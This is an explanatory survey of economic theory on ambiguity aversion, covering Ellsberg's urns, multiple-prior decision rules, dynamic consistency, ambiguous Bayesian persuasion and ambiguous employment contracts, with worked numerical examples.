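# Exploiting Ambiguity Aversion: Ambiguous Contracts, Mechanisms and Persuasion

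## What is ambiguity aversion, and what counts as exploiting it?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Someone shows it if they would rather bet on a fair coin than on a match between two teams they have never heard of, even when they can choose which team to back. Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty to which an agent cannot attach a single probability, and "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known. An ambiguity-averse agent reacts to how much it knows about the odds as well as to the odds themselves, so a seller, employer or adviser who controls the information may do better by deliberately leaving some of it vague. In a small literature from the past fifteen years or so, theorists have worked out when this vagueness benefits the party who sets the terms, whom they call the designer.

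### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for both red and black, they would rather bet on a draw from Urn II than from Urn I.

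No single prior produces both choices. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to red in Urn I. Preferring Urn II for red means *p* is below ½. Preferring Urn II for black means 1 − *p* is below ½, so *p* is above ½. Risk aversion doesn't explain the choices either. Every bet has the same two outcomes, so any agent with a prior picks the bet more likely to win.

Ellsberg's other urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

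| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. The second pair of bets is the first pair with $100 added on yellow, so the switch violates the sure-thing principle, the axiom that a payoff common to both options should not affect the choice between them. Leonard Savage based his theory of subjective probability on this axiom, yet Ellsberg reports that Savage himself, when tested, was among those who wanted to keep these choices after reflection. People will also accept somewhat worse odds to avoid ambiguity. Many of Ellsberg's respondents still chose Urn II when its winning colour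 fell to 49 balls in 100, though they switch at some point as the known odds worsen.

### Rules for choosing without a single prior

The standard fix replaces the agent's single prior with a set of priors *C*, the probability distributions that the agent considers possible. In the three-colour urn, the widest reasonable set fixes the probability of red at 1/3 and lets the probability of black range from 0 to 2/3. With utility 1 for $100 and 0 for $0, a Bayesian agent, who has one prior and maximizes expected utility, values the bet on black at 1/3 if that prior splits the 60 balls evenly between black and the third colour.

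Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized the best-known alternative in 1989. A maxmin agent ranks each option *f* by its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}E_p[u(f)]$$

The bet on black is then worth 0, as though none of the 60 balls were black, while the bet on red keeps its value of 1/3. The agent still prefers red with a narrower set, such as one where the probability of black ranges only from 1/4 to 5/12, which makes the bet on black worth 1/4. Ambiguity aversion comes from an axiom about hedging, which says that an agent who is indifferent between two options must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains. With the original, wider set, the maxmin agent therefore values the coin toss at 1/3 and a bet on either colour alone at 0.

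Alpha-maxmin gives the best case some weight too:

$$V(f)=\alpha\min_{p\in C}E_p[u(f)]+(1-\alpha)\max_{p\in C}E_p[u(f)]$$

With α = 3/4 the bet on black is worth ¾ · 0 + ¼ · 2/3 = 1/6. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, warn against reading α as the agent's degree of aversion, because choices do not determine α and the set separately. In this urn, an agent with α = 2/3 and the widest set makes the same choices as a maxmin agent who is sure that black and yellow each have probability at least 2/9.

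The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, puts weights μ on the priors themselves and averages a function φ of the expected utilities:

$$V(f)=\sum_{p}\mu(p)\,\varphi\big(E_p[u(f)]\big)$$

A concave φ penalizes options whose expected utility varies across priors. Suppose φ is the square root, and "all 60 are black" and "all 60 are yellow" each get weight ½. The bet on black then has value ½√(2/3) ≈ 0.41, and the bet on red has value √(1/3) ≈ 0.58. Squaring the value for black gives 1/6, so that bet is worth as much as a known 1/6 chance of the prize. With a linear φ it would be worth 1/3, as it is for a Bayesian. As ambiguity aversion grows without bound, the model approaches maxmin.

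Epsilon-contamination starts from a best estimate *p*₀ and mixes in a share ε of worst-case thinking over a set *D* of distributions that the agent cannot rule out:

$$V(f)=(1-\varepsilon)E_{p_0}[u(f)]+\varepsilon\min_{p\in D}E_p[u(f)]$$

This is the rule Ellsberg proposed, with 1 − ε as the agent's confidence in the estimate. With an even estimate, which gives black probability 1/3, and ε = 3/4, the bet on black is worth ¼ · 1/3 = 1/12. If a sample from the urn raises the agent's confidence so that ε falls to 1/4, the bet is worth 1/4. The rule is maxmin applied to a set of priors, each a mixture of the estimate and a distribution in *D*. Ellsberg kept the probability of red at 1/3 in every distribution in *D*. If *D* instead contains all distributions, as in the robust-statistics version, the bet on red is also worth only 1/12 when ε = 3/4, and the preference for red disappears.

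Truman Bewley's model, which Machina and Siniscalchi also review, drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. The agent prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set. If the priors disagree, as they do over red and black, the agent cannot rank the two options, and Bewley assumes that it then keeps its default, which he calls inertia.

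Most results on deliberate ambiguity assume maxmin agents, largely because the minimum is easy to work with. But as Klibanoff and colleagues explain, a wide set of priors may reflect either thin information or a cautious temperament, and the maxmin formula doesn't separate the two. If we treat the set as pure information, then every maxmin agent is as averse to ambiguity as possible, and results proved for such agents may not hold for less averse ones.

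It is also unclear how well any of these rules describes people. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, cite a survey of 39 Ellsberg-type experiments in which slightly more than half of subjects, on average, counted as ambiguity averse. In their own experiment, subjects could bet on drawing white from an urn with 49 white balls in 100, or on drawing a colour of their choice, green or yellow, from an urn with an unknown mix of the two. Before seeing two sample draws, with replacement, from the unknown urn, they had to say what they would bet after each possible pair. When the draws are one green and one yellow, betting on whichever colour came first wins half the time whatever the urn's mix, because the two orders are equally likely. Betting on white wins only 49% of the time. Yet 17 of the 27 subjects chose white after both mixed pairs, and 18 made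 some choice that a better rule beats for practically every composition of the urn. Maxmin, the smooth model and Bewley's model all rule out such choices. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the theorems about exploiting maxmin agents do not automatically apply to people.

### When the plan and the later choice differ

In many of the devices for exploiting ambiguity aversion, the agent receives information and then acts. The usual assumption is full Bayesian updating, in which the agent applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and then takes the worst case over the updated set. Ambiguity-averse agents often lack dynamic consistency, the property that an agent still wants to follow its best plan after receiving the information.

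Machina and Siniscalchi show this with the three-colour urn. Suppose the agent receives $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns so and must then bet on red or black. Beforehand, planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which is known to win with probability 2/3. Planning to bet on red amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which might win with probability only 1/3. The maxmin agent therefore plans to bet on black.

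The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If black has prior probability *b*, its updated probability is *b*/(1/3 + *b*), which ranges from 0 to 2/3 as *b* does. Red's ranges from 1/3 to 1. Red's worst-case probability is therefore 1/3 and black's is 0, so the agent bets on red. Before the news, any shortage of black balls was offset by extra yellow ones, but the news rules out yellow and removes that offset. A Bayesian agent with a single prior never reverses its choice in this way.

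Foresight does not solve the problem. Suppose the same agent is offered, at the start, a coin flip for $100 in place of the whole arrangement. If it foresees its own switch to red, it values continuing at 1/3 and takes the coin flip, which is worth 1/2. It gives up a plan worth 2/3 because it knows it cannot stick to it.

An agent can stay dynamically consistent if it keeps counting the $100 it would have won on yellow, and some updating rules work this way. These rules violate consequentialism, the principle that only outcomes still possible should matter to a choice. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues note in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* that ambiguity aversion generally forces an agent to give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. They had subjects choose before and after a signal in a variant of Ellsberg's urn, and found that most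 of the ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied consequentialism. This gives some support to modelling agents as looking only forward.

### Three things "exploitation" can mean

A claim that someone "exploits" an ambiguity-averse agent may be about the designer's income, the agent's welfare, or a strict kind of incoherence in the agent's trades. Exploitation in one sense need not imply exploitation in the others.

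The designer's gain is how much more the designer earns with ambiguity than with the best unambiguous scheme. It doesn't include the participants' gains or losses. *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (Bose and Renou, 2011) gives an example in which the designer wants two people to report private information truthfully, so as to pick an efficient outcome, one where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. No unambiguous scheme achieves this, but one with deliberately ambiguous messages does. Each participant ends up with a payoff of 1 or 2 in every case, so if staying out is worth 0, the designer gains and neither participant is worse off than if they had stayed out.

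The agent's harm is its loss relative to a stated benchmark, so it depends on the benchmark chosen. The agent in the earlier example planned on black and switched to red. By its own worst-case reckoning beforehand, the switch cut the value of the arrangement from 2/3 to 1/3. Measured by the balls actually in the urn, the switch can hurt or help. With 50 black and 10 yellow, it lowers the chance of winning from 60 in 90 to 40 in 90. With 10 black and 50 yellow, it raises the chance from 60 in 90 to 80 in 90. A departure from the plan and an average loss of money therefore have to be shown separately.

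A sure loss is a series of individually accepted trades that leaves the agent worse off in every state. Suppose the same agent now values money in proportion to its amount and holds the "red or yellow" bet. A trader offers to exchange it for "black or yellow" for a $5 fee, and the agent accepts because the worst-case value rises from about $33 to $67. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the trader offers to swap black back for red for another $5. The agent accepts again, since black is now worth $0 in the worst case and red $33. If the ball is red or black, the agent ends up with its original bet and $10 less. If the ball is yellow, it collects the same $100 the original bet would have paid but has spent $5 on the first trade, so it loses in all three states. This works only if the agent considers each offer on its own, because an agent who foresaw the second trade would refuse the first.

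This literature more often describes harm without a sure loss. Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, describes a politician whose ambiguous policy trial leads a maxmin voter to keep the status quo every time, although the voter had ranked "always take the new policy" strictly higher beforehand. The politician gains and the voter does worse by his own earlier ranking, but the loss is not sure because the new policy would have turned out badly in one of the two possible states. Cheng also finds that a persuader who is less ambiguity averse than the listener can profit even when the listener carries out exactly the plan he judged best at the outset.

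### What the models take for granted

Nearly all of these results assume commitment, meaning that the designer makes an announcement before events unfold and cannot revise it after seeing what happens. The announcement is a set of possible rules, such as two ways of turning test results into messages. The agent knows the whole set but not which rule applies, so it is not deceived, because the rule that applies is one of those announced.

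The choice among the rules must also come from a source whose outcome the designer does not already know, so a designer who merely keeps quiet about a decision it has already made does not meet the condition. Cheng points out that if the designer picked the rule, the listener could work out which one from the designer's interests, and the ambiguity would shrink or vanish. Ellsberg had noticed the same difficulty in the laboratory, where a subject may ask whether the experimenter has rigged the urn and, if so, in which direction. Cheng proposes leaving the choice to a third party or to a draw from an Ellsberg urn. Bose and Renou imagine a tax authority that decides whom to audit by drawing from an urn whose proportions are unknown. This device is less artificial if the urn can be replaced by some outside process whose odds neither side knows.

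## How can ambiguous evidence push a cautious listener to the safe option?

Cheng's politician wants a voter to keep the status quo. She designs the policy trial but can't falsify its results. How much she gains from making the trial ambiguous depends on how well she could persuade the voter with a trial whose odds are all known.

### What unambiguous evidence can do

The benchmark is Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. A sender commits to an experiment, a rule giving the probability of each message in each state of the world. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, updates by Bayes' rule and acts. The sender may choose any experiment, but the receiver's updated beliefs, weighted by how often each message arrives, must average to the prior.

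The voter example has two equally likely states, good and bad. Suppose the new policy is worth 2 to the voter in the good state and −1 in the bad state, while the status quo is worth 0 in both. Without evidence, the voter expects ½ from the new policy and chooses it. If the bad state has probability *q*, the new policy's expected value is 2(1 − *q*) − *q*, which falls to 0 at *q* = 2/3. He keeps the status quo when *q* is at least 2/3, since these models break ties in the sender's favour.

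The politician's best unambiguous trial always reports "bad" in the bad state, and reports "good" and "bad" equally often in the good state. The report "bad" then arrives with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾ and raises the voter's probability of the bad state to exactly 2/3. No other unambiguous trial does better, because every message that leads him to keep the status quo must raise that probability to at least 2/3. His probability must still average ½ across all messages, so such messages can arrive at most three quarters of the time. The voter gains nothing from this trial. He adopts the new policy a quarter of the time, always in the good state, so his expected payoff is ¼ · 2 = ½, the same as without any evidence.

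### A revealing test with unspecified meanings

Now suppose the politician announces a trial that reveals the state perfectly through one of two messages, A and B. A third party decides which message goes with which state by drawing from an urn of unknown composition. After either message, a voter who uses full Bayesian updating gives the bad state probability 0 under one assignment and 1 under the other. The new policy is then worth −1 in the worst case, so a maxmin voter keeps the status quo. Cheng concludes that the politician therefore wins every time instead of three quarters of the time.

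The voter initially knew that the bad state had probability ½, and either message widens that to a range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this dilation. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018), which introduced ambiguous experiments into persuasion, illustrates it with a fair coin that someone tosses once and then either tosses again or turns over, without telling you which. The second result has a ½ chance of being heads until you see the first, after which you can no longer assign it a single probability.

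Before any message arrives, the voter can rank his possible plans:

| Plan | Value if A means "good" | Value if B means "good" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the new policy | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| New policy only after A | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| New policy only after B | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| Always the status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this calculation, the voter should always choose the new policy, and no randomized plan does better. Whatever the rule, being wrong after one message is offset by being right after the other. Once a message has arrived, the voter considers only that message and the offset disappears, as it did for the agent in the three-colour urn who learned that the ball was not yellow. In the urn, though, the switch could raise or lower the chance of winning. Here the two states are equally likely under both rules, so he loses ½ on average by always keeping the status quo, compared with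 either no evidence or the best unambiguous trial.

Beauchêne and colleagues open with an example that has the same structure. A drug company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic that may not work. In Pahlke's (2019) *A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion*, the brand-name drug is worth 2 to the physician, and the generic is worth 3 if effective and −1 if not. If the generic has a one-in-eight chance of being ineffective, the physician expects 2.5 from it and prescribes it. With unambiguous studies, the company can get its drug prescribed half the time. With a study whose results could be read either way, the company always gets its drug prescribed, and the physician gets 2 instead of the 2.5 she would expect with no communication.

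### Synonyms

In both examples, the two messages leave the receiver with the same set of updated beliefs. Beauchêne and colleagues call such messages synonyms. The role of synonyms is easier to see when the physician has three options. Suppose the company now sells an old drug and a new one, and the new one is equally likely to be good or poor.

| Prescription | Company's payoff | Physician's payoff if the new drug is poor | Physician's payoff if it is good |
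|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor's generic | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Company's old drug | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Company's new drug | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The physician prescribes the new drug if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4, the generic if that probability is below 1/4, and the old drug in between. The best unambiguous study leads her to assign that probability a value of 1/4 or 3/4, equally often, and earns the company ½ on average.

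The company wants the encouraging message to arrive more often. If the discouraging message left the physician's belief at 0 instead of 1/4, the encouraging one could still leave it at 3/4 and arrive two thirds of the time, because 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2. But at 0 she prescribes the generic. So the company adds a second possible rule, under which the same discouraging message leaves her belief at 1/4. After that message, she now holds both beliefs, 0 and 1/4. In the worst case the generic is worth only 2, the same as the old drug, and she stays with the old drug.

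This earns the company 2/3 under the first rule but still only ½ under the second. If the company is a maxmin agent too, it counts only the ½ and has gained nothing. Synonyms solve this problem. Suppose every message comes in a red and a blue version. The third party draws between two composite rules:

- Use the first rule in red with probability 0.9, and the second rule in blue with probability 0.1.
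- Use the first rule in blue with probability 0.9, and the second rule in red with probability 0.1.

Either way the company earns 0.9 · 2/3 + 0.1 · ½ = 0.65, so it no longer faces any ambiguity, and it can get as close to 2/3 as it likes by raising the 0.9. A physician who sees a discouraging message in either colour still cannot tell which of the original rules produced it.

The physician could hedge in the same way by planning to prescribe the generic after a discouraging message of either colour. That plan is worth 2.3 under both composite rules, while what she actually does is worth 2. Before the company added the colours, the plan guaranteed her only 2, so she had no reason to regret staying with the old drug. Adding the colours gives the company its gain and also makes her later choice conflict with her best plan.

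Beauchêne and colleagues show that ambiguity gives the sender extra freedom because the frequency of each message may differ from rule to rule, though the receiver's beliefs must still average out to the prior under each rule separately. Two rules are always enough to reach the sender's best value. When ambiguity beats Bayesian persuasion, the sender's best scheme must, except in knife-edge cases, contain at least two messages that lead to the same action.

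### Which senders gain

Ambiguity helps the sender most clearly when the sender prefers one action in every state, that action has the highest worst-case payoff for the receiver, and the receiver would not choose it on the prior alone. Beauchêne and colleagues prove that the sender can then get that action every time by making every message compatible with every state. No unambiguous experiment can do this, because an action that was best for the receiver after every message would also be best on average, and the receiver would have chosen it without any evidence.

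Ambiguity pushes the receiver towards safe actions, so it is of little use to a sender who wants the receiver to take a risk. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024) study games with a default action that the sender likes least, where the receiver takes each other action only when sufficiently confident of the state that matches it. They assume that the receiver follows the smooth ambiguity model and updates in the inconsistent way. Ambiguity never helps the sender if the default is the safe action. It does help if another action is safe, the receiver is sufficiently ambiguity-averse, and unambiguous evidence cannot already eliminate the default.

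In the voter's case, the outcome can depend heavily on how averse he is to ambiguity. Suppose he follows the smooth model, with equal weights on the two rules and φ(*x*) = −*e*^(−*ax*), where a larger *a* means more ambiguity aversion. If he can randomize, he picks the new policy with probability ln 2/(3*a*) after either message. At *a* = ½, the status quo survives only 54% of the time, compared with 75% under unambiguous evidence. Ambiguous evidence is better for the politician only if *a* exceeds about 0.92, and the status quo is certain to survive only in the maxmin extreme.

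Ambiguity can also shift a choice without pushing it all the way to a safe option. In an example from Beauchêne and colleagues, an adviser knows a number ω, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and wants the receiver's action to equal it. The receiver wants the action to equal ω + *b*, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the action and its target. With unambiguous messages, the adviser does best by revealing ω exactly and accepting a loss of *b*². With ambiguous ones, the adviser can name an interval and add a message that means "at the very bottom" under one rule and "anywhere above that" under the other. A maxmin receiver guards against both readings by acting as if ω were a third of the way up the interval instead of halfway, which offsets part of the bias *b*. If *b* = 1/6, dividing the range into four equal intervals cuts the adviser's average loss from 1/36 to 1/48.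 The receiver's average loss is 1/144, compared with 0 under full disclosure and 1/12 with no information.

Whether the receiver is harmed therefore depends on the game and on whether the receiver can refuse to listen. If the voter could refuse beforehand, the politician would have to leave him at least the payoff of ½ he expects without evidence. The voter could then keep the status quo in the good state at most half as often as in the bad state, which again caps the probability of the status quo at three quarters. By the same arithmetic, the drug company in the two-drug case could do no better than it does without ambiguity. With three actions, the sender can still gain from ambiguity. Beauchêne and colleagues construct a game in which Bayesian persuasion earns the sender ½ and an ambiguous scheme earns 5/9, even though no receiver, whatever her payoffs, would expect beforehand to do better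 by ignoring it.

### Why the gain vanishes when the voter keeps to his plan

Cheng proves that if the sender and receiver are both maxmin agents and the receiver is dynamically consistent, the sender can do no better with ambiguity than with Bayesian persuasion. The receiver may be consistent because of the way he updates or because he can commit to a plan.

Let Π be the set of experiments the sender announces, and let *f* be a plan for what the receiver will do after each message. Write *V*_R(π, *f*) and *V*_S(π, *f*) for the receiver's and the sender's expected payoffs if the experiment is π and the receiver follows *f*. The proof has four steps.

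1. The receiver picks the plan *f*\* with the highest worst-case value over Π and carries it out. This step uses dynamic consistency. A receiver who re-optimizes after each message may end up doing something else, and the rest of the argument would not apply to him.

2. The order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped:

$$\max_f\min_{\pi\in\Pi}V_R(\pi,f)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\max_f V_R(\pi,f)$$

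This is Sion's minimax theorem. It requires payoffs to be linear in both the plan and the experiment, and the sets of plans and experiments to be compact and convex, so the receiver must be able to randomize. *f*\* is therefore a best response to some single experiment π\* in Π.

3. The sender could have announced π\* alone, and the receiver would still have been willing to follow *f*\*. This uses the sender's power to commit to any experiment, together with the convention that ties go to the sender.

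4. The sender values the ambiguous announcement at its worst case, which cannot exceed what π\* delivers:

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}V_S(\pi,f^*)\le V_S(\pi^*,f^*)$$

This step needs a maxmin sender who also regards π\* as possible. Bayesian persuasion already allows π\*, so ambiguity has added nothing.

In the voter's case *f*\* is "always the new policy", and π\* can be an even mixture of the two rules, which is pure noise. A consistent voter therefore treats the revealing test as uninformative. The politician never gets the status quo, and would have done better with the unambiguous trial.

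Beauchêne and colleagues also show that the sender gains nothing from ambiguity, but only when the sender is limited to schemes under which every possible receiver would be consistent. Such schemes leave a single updated belief after each message. Cheng lets the sender use any scheme and changes only the receiver's behaviour, which isolates dynamic inconsistency as the source of the gain. Cheng's theorem extends to receivers with a much wider class of ambiguity-averse preferences. It doesn't hold for every sender, because step 4 fails for a sender who gives some weight to better cases, and such a sender can sometimes gain from ambiguity even when the receiver is consistent. This exception doesn't help the politician or the company selling a single drug, because Cheng and colleagues show that, in their smooth model, ambiguity never does better than Bayesian persuasion against a consistent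 receiver with only two actions.

The theorem also assumes that both sides share a single prior over the states. Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, explains that combining several priors with several experiments can produce a non-convex set of joint distributions. The plan *f*\* may then be a best response only to a blend of different priors and experiments, not to any single experiment in Π, so step 3 can fail. Cheng recovers the no-gain result for two states and two actions and leaves larger games open.

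### Is the voter really inconsistent?

Pahlke argues that a receiver who behaves this way need not count as inconsistent. She describes the receiver's beliefs before a message arrives as beliefs over pairs of states and messages, and makes the set of these beliefs "rectangular", which means that if it contains certain odds for the messages and certain updated beliefs after each one, it must also contain every way of combining them. She proves that with such a set, the receiver's choices after each message are also optimal before any message arrives. *Dynamic consistency in incomplete information games with multiple priors* (Pahlke, 2022) extends the approach to multi-stage games.

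For the voter, the construction combines "A means bad" from one rule with "B means bad" from the other, producing a distribution in which the bad state is certain. "Always the new policy" is then worth −1 in the worst case even before a message arrives, so "always the status quo" becomes the best plan.

The mathematics is right, but the added distributions contradict the equal odds of the two states, which both sides know. Cheng objects that the resulting preferences are no longer the voter's original ones, and that the approach amounts to judging everything from the later standpoint. The approach also makes the reversal happen earlier. The voter values the new policy at ½ until the politician announces the test and at −1 immediately afterwards, although the announcement has told him nothing about the policy. Pahlke's beliefs do remove the conflict between the voter's plan and his later choice,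 so he no longer does worse by the standard he holds once the test is announced. He still loses ½ on average, because that loss depends only on the odds of the two states.

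## How can an employer pay less by leaving a contract ambiguous?

The employer profits from an ambiguous contract because a maxmin agent judges each way of doing the job by the reading of the contract that is worst for him if he works that way. The politician's ambiguous trial works because the voter rethinks his choice after each message, but the contract doesn't require the agent to change his mind, since no news arrives between signing and working.

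### Paying for results when effort is hidden

In the standard model of hired work, an agent chooses among several actions, each with a cost to him and a probability of producing each outcome. The employer (the "principal") sees the outcome but not the action, so she can base payments only on the outcome. Both sides care only about expected money. Limited liability, the condition that payments cannot be negative, rules out trivial solutions such as selling the agent the whole business for a fixed fee. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, suggest applications such as paying influencers, or paying an AI agent by the results of a marketing campaign.

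In *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), the employer announces a set of payment rules instead of one. The paper adapts this idea from work on ambiguous selling mechanisms. The agent knows the set but not which rule will apply. He values each action at the lowest expected pay that any rule in the set gives for it, minus the action's cost. In practice, a vague phrase such as "due diligence" or "superior materials" could create such a set.

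Their second example is abstract, but it fits a salesperson who can cover an East region, a West region or both. A sale is worth 2 to the employer. The last three columns of the table show the salesperson's expected pay minus his cost under three payment rules.

| Action | Cost | Result | 1 for any sale | 3/2 for an East sale only | 3/2 for a West sale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither region | 0 | No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
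| East only | 1/4 | East sale half the time | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| West only | 1/4 | West sale half the time | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both regions | 3/4 | One sale, equally likely East or West | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With an ordinary contract, the employer must pay 1 per sale to get both regions covered. Adding West to East costs the salesperson another 1/2 and produces a West sale half the time, so a West sale has to pay at least 1, and so does an East sale by the same reasoning. On average, the employer keeps 1 and the salesperson gets 1/4. If the employer paid for only one region, she would keep 3/4.

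Now suppose the employer announces that she will pay 3/2 for a sale in one region and nothing for a sale in the other, without specifying which region counts. Written as payments for no sale, an East sale and a West sale, the two possible rules are (0, 3/2, 0) and (0, 0, 3/2). Covering both regions earns the salesperson 3/4 on average under either rule, which equals his cost. Covering only East loses him 1/4 if the West rule applies, and covering only West loses him 1/4 if the East rule applies. Each rule deters one of these shortcuts, and no single rule could deter both for so little pay. The employer now keeps 5/4 and the salesperson nets 0. Compared with the best ordinary contract, she gains 1/4 and he loses 1/4, though he is no worse off than if he had turned down the job.

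The ambiguity affects only the shortcuts, because covering both regions pays the same under either rule. It deters the salesperson from covering a single region only if he fears, whichever region he picks, that the other region's rule applies. A Bayesian salesperson must give at least one rule a probability of ½ or more, so he could earn at least 1/8 by covering only that rule's region. The ambiguity would also fail to deter a maxmin salesperson who could commit to tossing a coin between the regions. An alpha-maxmin salesperson accepts the employer's terms only if he puts a weight of at least 2/3 on the worst case. If the weight α is between ½ and 2/3, the employer has to raise his expected pay to 1/(2α), and at α = ½ these rules save her nothing.

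### Why the threat is credible

If one rule cost the employer less than the other, the agent could guess that she would always choose it, just as Cheng's listener could work out the sender's rule from his interests. Dütting and colleagues therefore require consistency, which means that every rule in the set must cost the employer the same in expectation when the agent takes the intended action. Both rules in the example cost her 3/4, so she has no reason to favour either.

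This requirement never reduces what the employer can earn. If one rule is more generous than the cheapest, she can scale down all its payments until the two cost the same. The worker's worst-case payoff from the intended action then stays the same, and the worst-case payoff from any other action cannot rise.

Even with consistency, the employer must commit to a rule before seeing the outcome, as the model assumes. Otherwise, the employer would apply the West rule to every East sale and the East rule to every West sale, and would never pay anything. An agent who expected never to be paid would not work.

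### Which actions become possible

Ambiguity also lets the employer induce actions that no ordinary contract can. An ordinary contract has a single payment rule, so a random mixture of actions is worth the average of its parts to the agent. Suppose some mixture of other actions produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities as the intended action, but at a lower average cost to him. The mixture is then worth more to him than the intended action, so at least one action in it must be too, and he will not choose the intended one.

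An ambiguous contract avoids this problem because the agent judges each action in the mixture by a different rule. Dütting and colleagues prove that such a contract can induce any action unless another action produces exactly the same outcome probabilities at a lower cost to the agent. For each alternative action, the employer finds the outcome with the highest ratio of probability under the intended action to probability under the alternative, and adds a rule that pays only for that outcome. She sets the payments high enough to deter every alternative.

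An employer can also use this extra power to induce a wasteful action. In another example, an agent can make either of two goods for certain at a cost of 10, or take an action that costs 11 and produces one or the other with equal probability. Both goods are worth 21 to the employer. The agent can also make either good carelessly at a cost of 8, with a 10% chance of losing the employer 200. To prevent carelessness, an ordinary contract must pay 20 for the chosen good, which leaves the employer 1 and the agent 10. No ordinary contract can induce the 11-cost action, since the agent could toss a coin to choose which good to make and get the same result for 10. An ambiguous contract that pays 22 for one good, without specifying which, does induce it. The employer then gets 10 and the agent nothing, so their combined payoff falls from 11 to 10.

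### How many rules the employer needs

The rules in these examples each pay for a single outcome, and Dütting and colleagues show that the employer never needs any other kind. Suppose an ambiguous contract induces an action with outcome probabilities *p_j* at an expected cost of *T*. Replace its rules with one rule for each outcome the action can produce, paying *T*/*p_j* for that outcome and nothing otherwise. Every new rule also costs *T*. Now take any old rule with payments *t_j*, and an alternative action with outcome probabilities *p′_j*. What the old rule would pay for the alternative is a weighted average of what the new rules would pay:

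$$\sum_j t_j p'_j=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{T\,p'_j}{p_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{p_j t_j}{T}$$

Because the weights *w_j* add up to 1, at least one new rule pays no more for the alternative than the old rule did, so the alternative stays unattractive.

The employer needs at most one rule per outcome, or one per alternative action if that is fewer. If the agent has only two actions, one rule is enough, so the employer gains nothing from ambiguity.

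If actions that take more effort make better outcomes relatively more likely (the monotone likelihood ratio property), two payment rules are enough, however many actions there are. One rule pays only for the best outcome the intended action can produce. It deters every action that takes less effort, because those actions are relatively bad at producing that outcome. The other rule pays only for the worst outcome the intended action can produce, and deters every action that takes more effort.

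Paying only for a mediocre result would look odd in a real contract, and fairness or regulation may require pay that never falls as results improve. The employer can then use step rules, which pay a fixed bonus at or above a threshold and nothing below it. In one example, outcomes are worth 0, 32, 33 or 34. The employer announces a bonus of either 11 for reaching 32 or 22 for reaching 33, without specifying which, and earns 21.5, compared with 21.4 under the best ordinary contract. Dütting and colleagues compare such contracts to university promotion rules that leave the thresholds and raises vague.

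Without the likelihood property, the employer may need nearly as many rules as there are actions. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) limits her to *k* rules. To find the best contract, she divides the unwanted actions into *k* groups and finds the cheapest ordinary contract that would deter each group alone. She then adds a flat amount to each of the cheaper contracts so that all *k* cost the same. She repeats this for every possible grouping and keeps the best result.

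In the main example, the intended action costs the agent 2/3 and brings the employer 2 on average, while each of three alternatives costs him nothing and brings her 1. With three payment rules, she pays 2/3 on average and keeps 4/3. With two, one rule must deter two alternatives, so her expected payment rises to 8/9 and she keeps 10/9. With a single rule, she would have to pay 4/3, so she does better to pay nothing and get 1 from an alternative.

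If there are *n* actions and no outcome is worth less than zero, an employer with *k* rules can always earn at least 1/(*n* − *k*) of what she could earn with unlimited rules. She never needs more than *n* − 1 rules, but having only *n* − 2 can halve her profit. Finding the best grouping is computationally hard (NP-hard) in general, whereas the best contract with unlimited rules is easy to compute.

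### How large the gain can be

If every outcome is worth at least zero to the employer, an ambiguous contract can earn her at most *n* − 1 times as much as the best ordinary one, where *n* counts doing nothing as an action. She can never earn more than *W*, the largest surplus that any action creates, and some ordinary commission always earns her at least *W*/(*n* − 1). As the commission rises gradually from zero, the agent switches to more productive actions. Each switch raises the surplus by no more than the employer's profit at that commission. The agent reaches the action with surplus *W* in at most *n* − 1 switches, so the employer's profit must be at least *W*/(*n* − 1) at one of those commissions.

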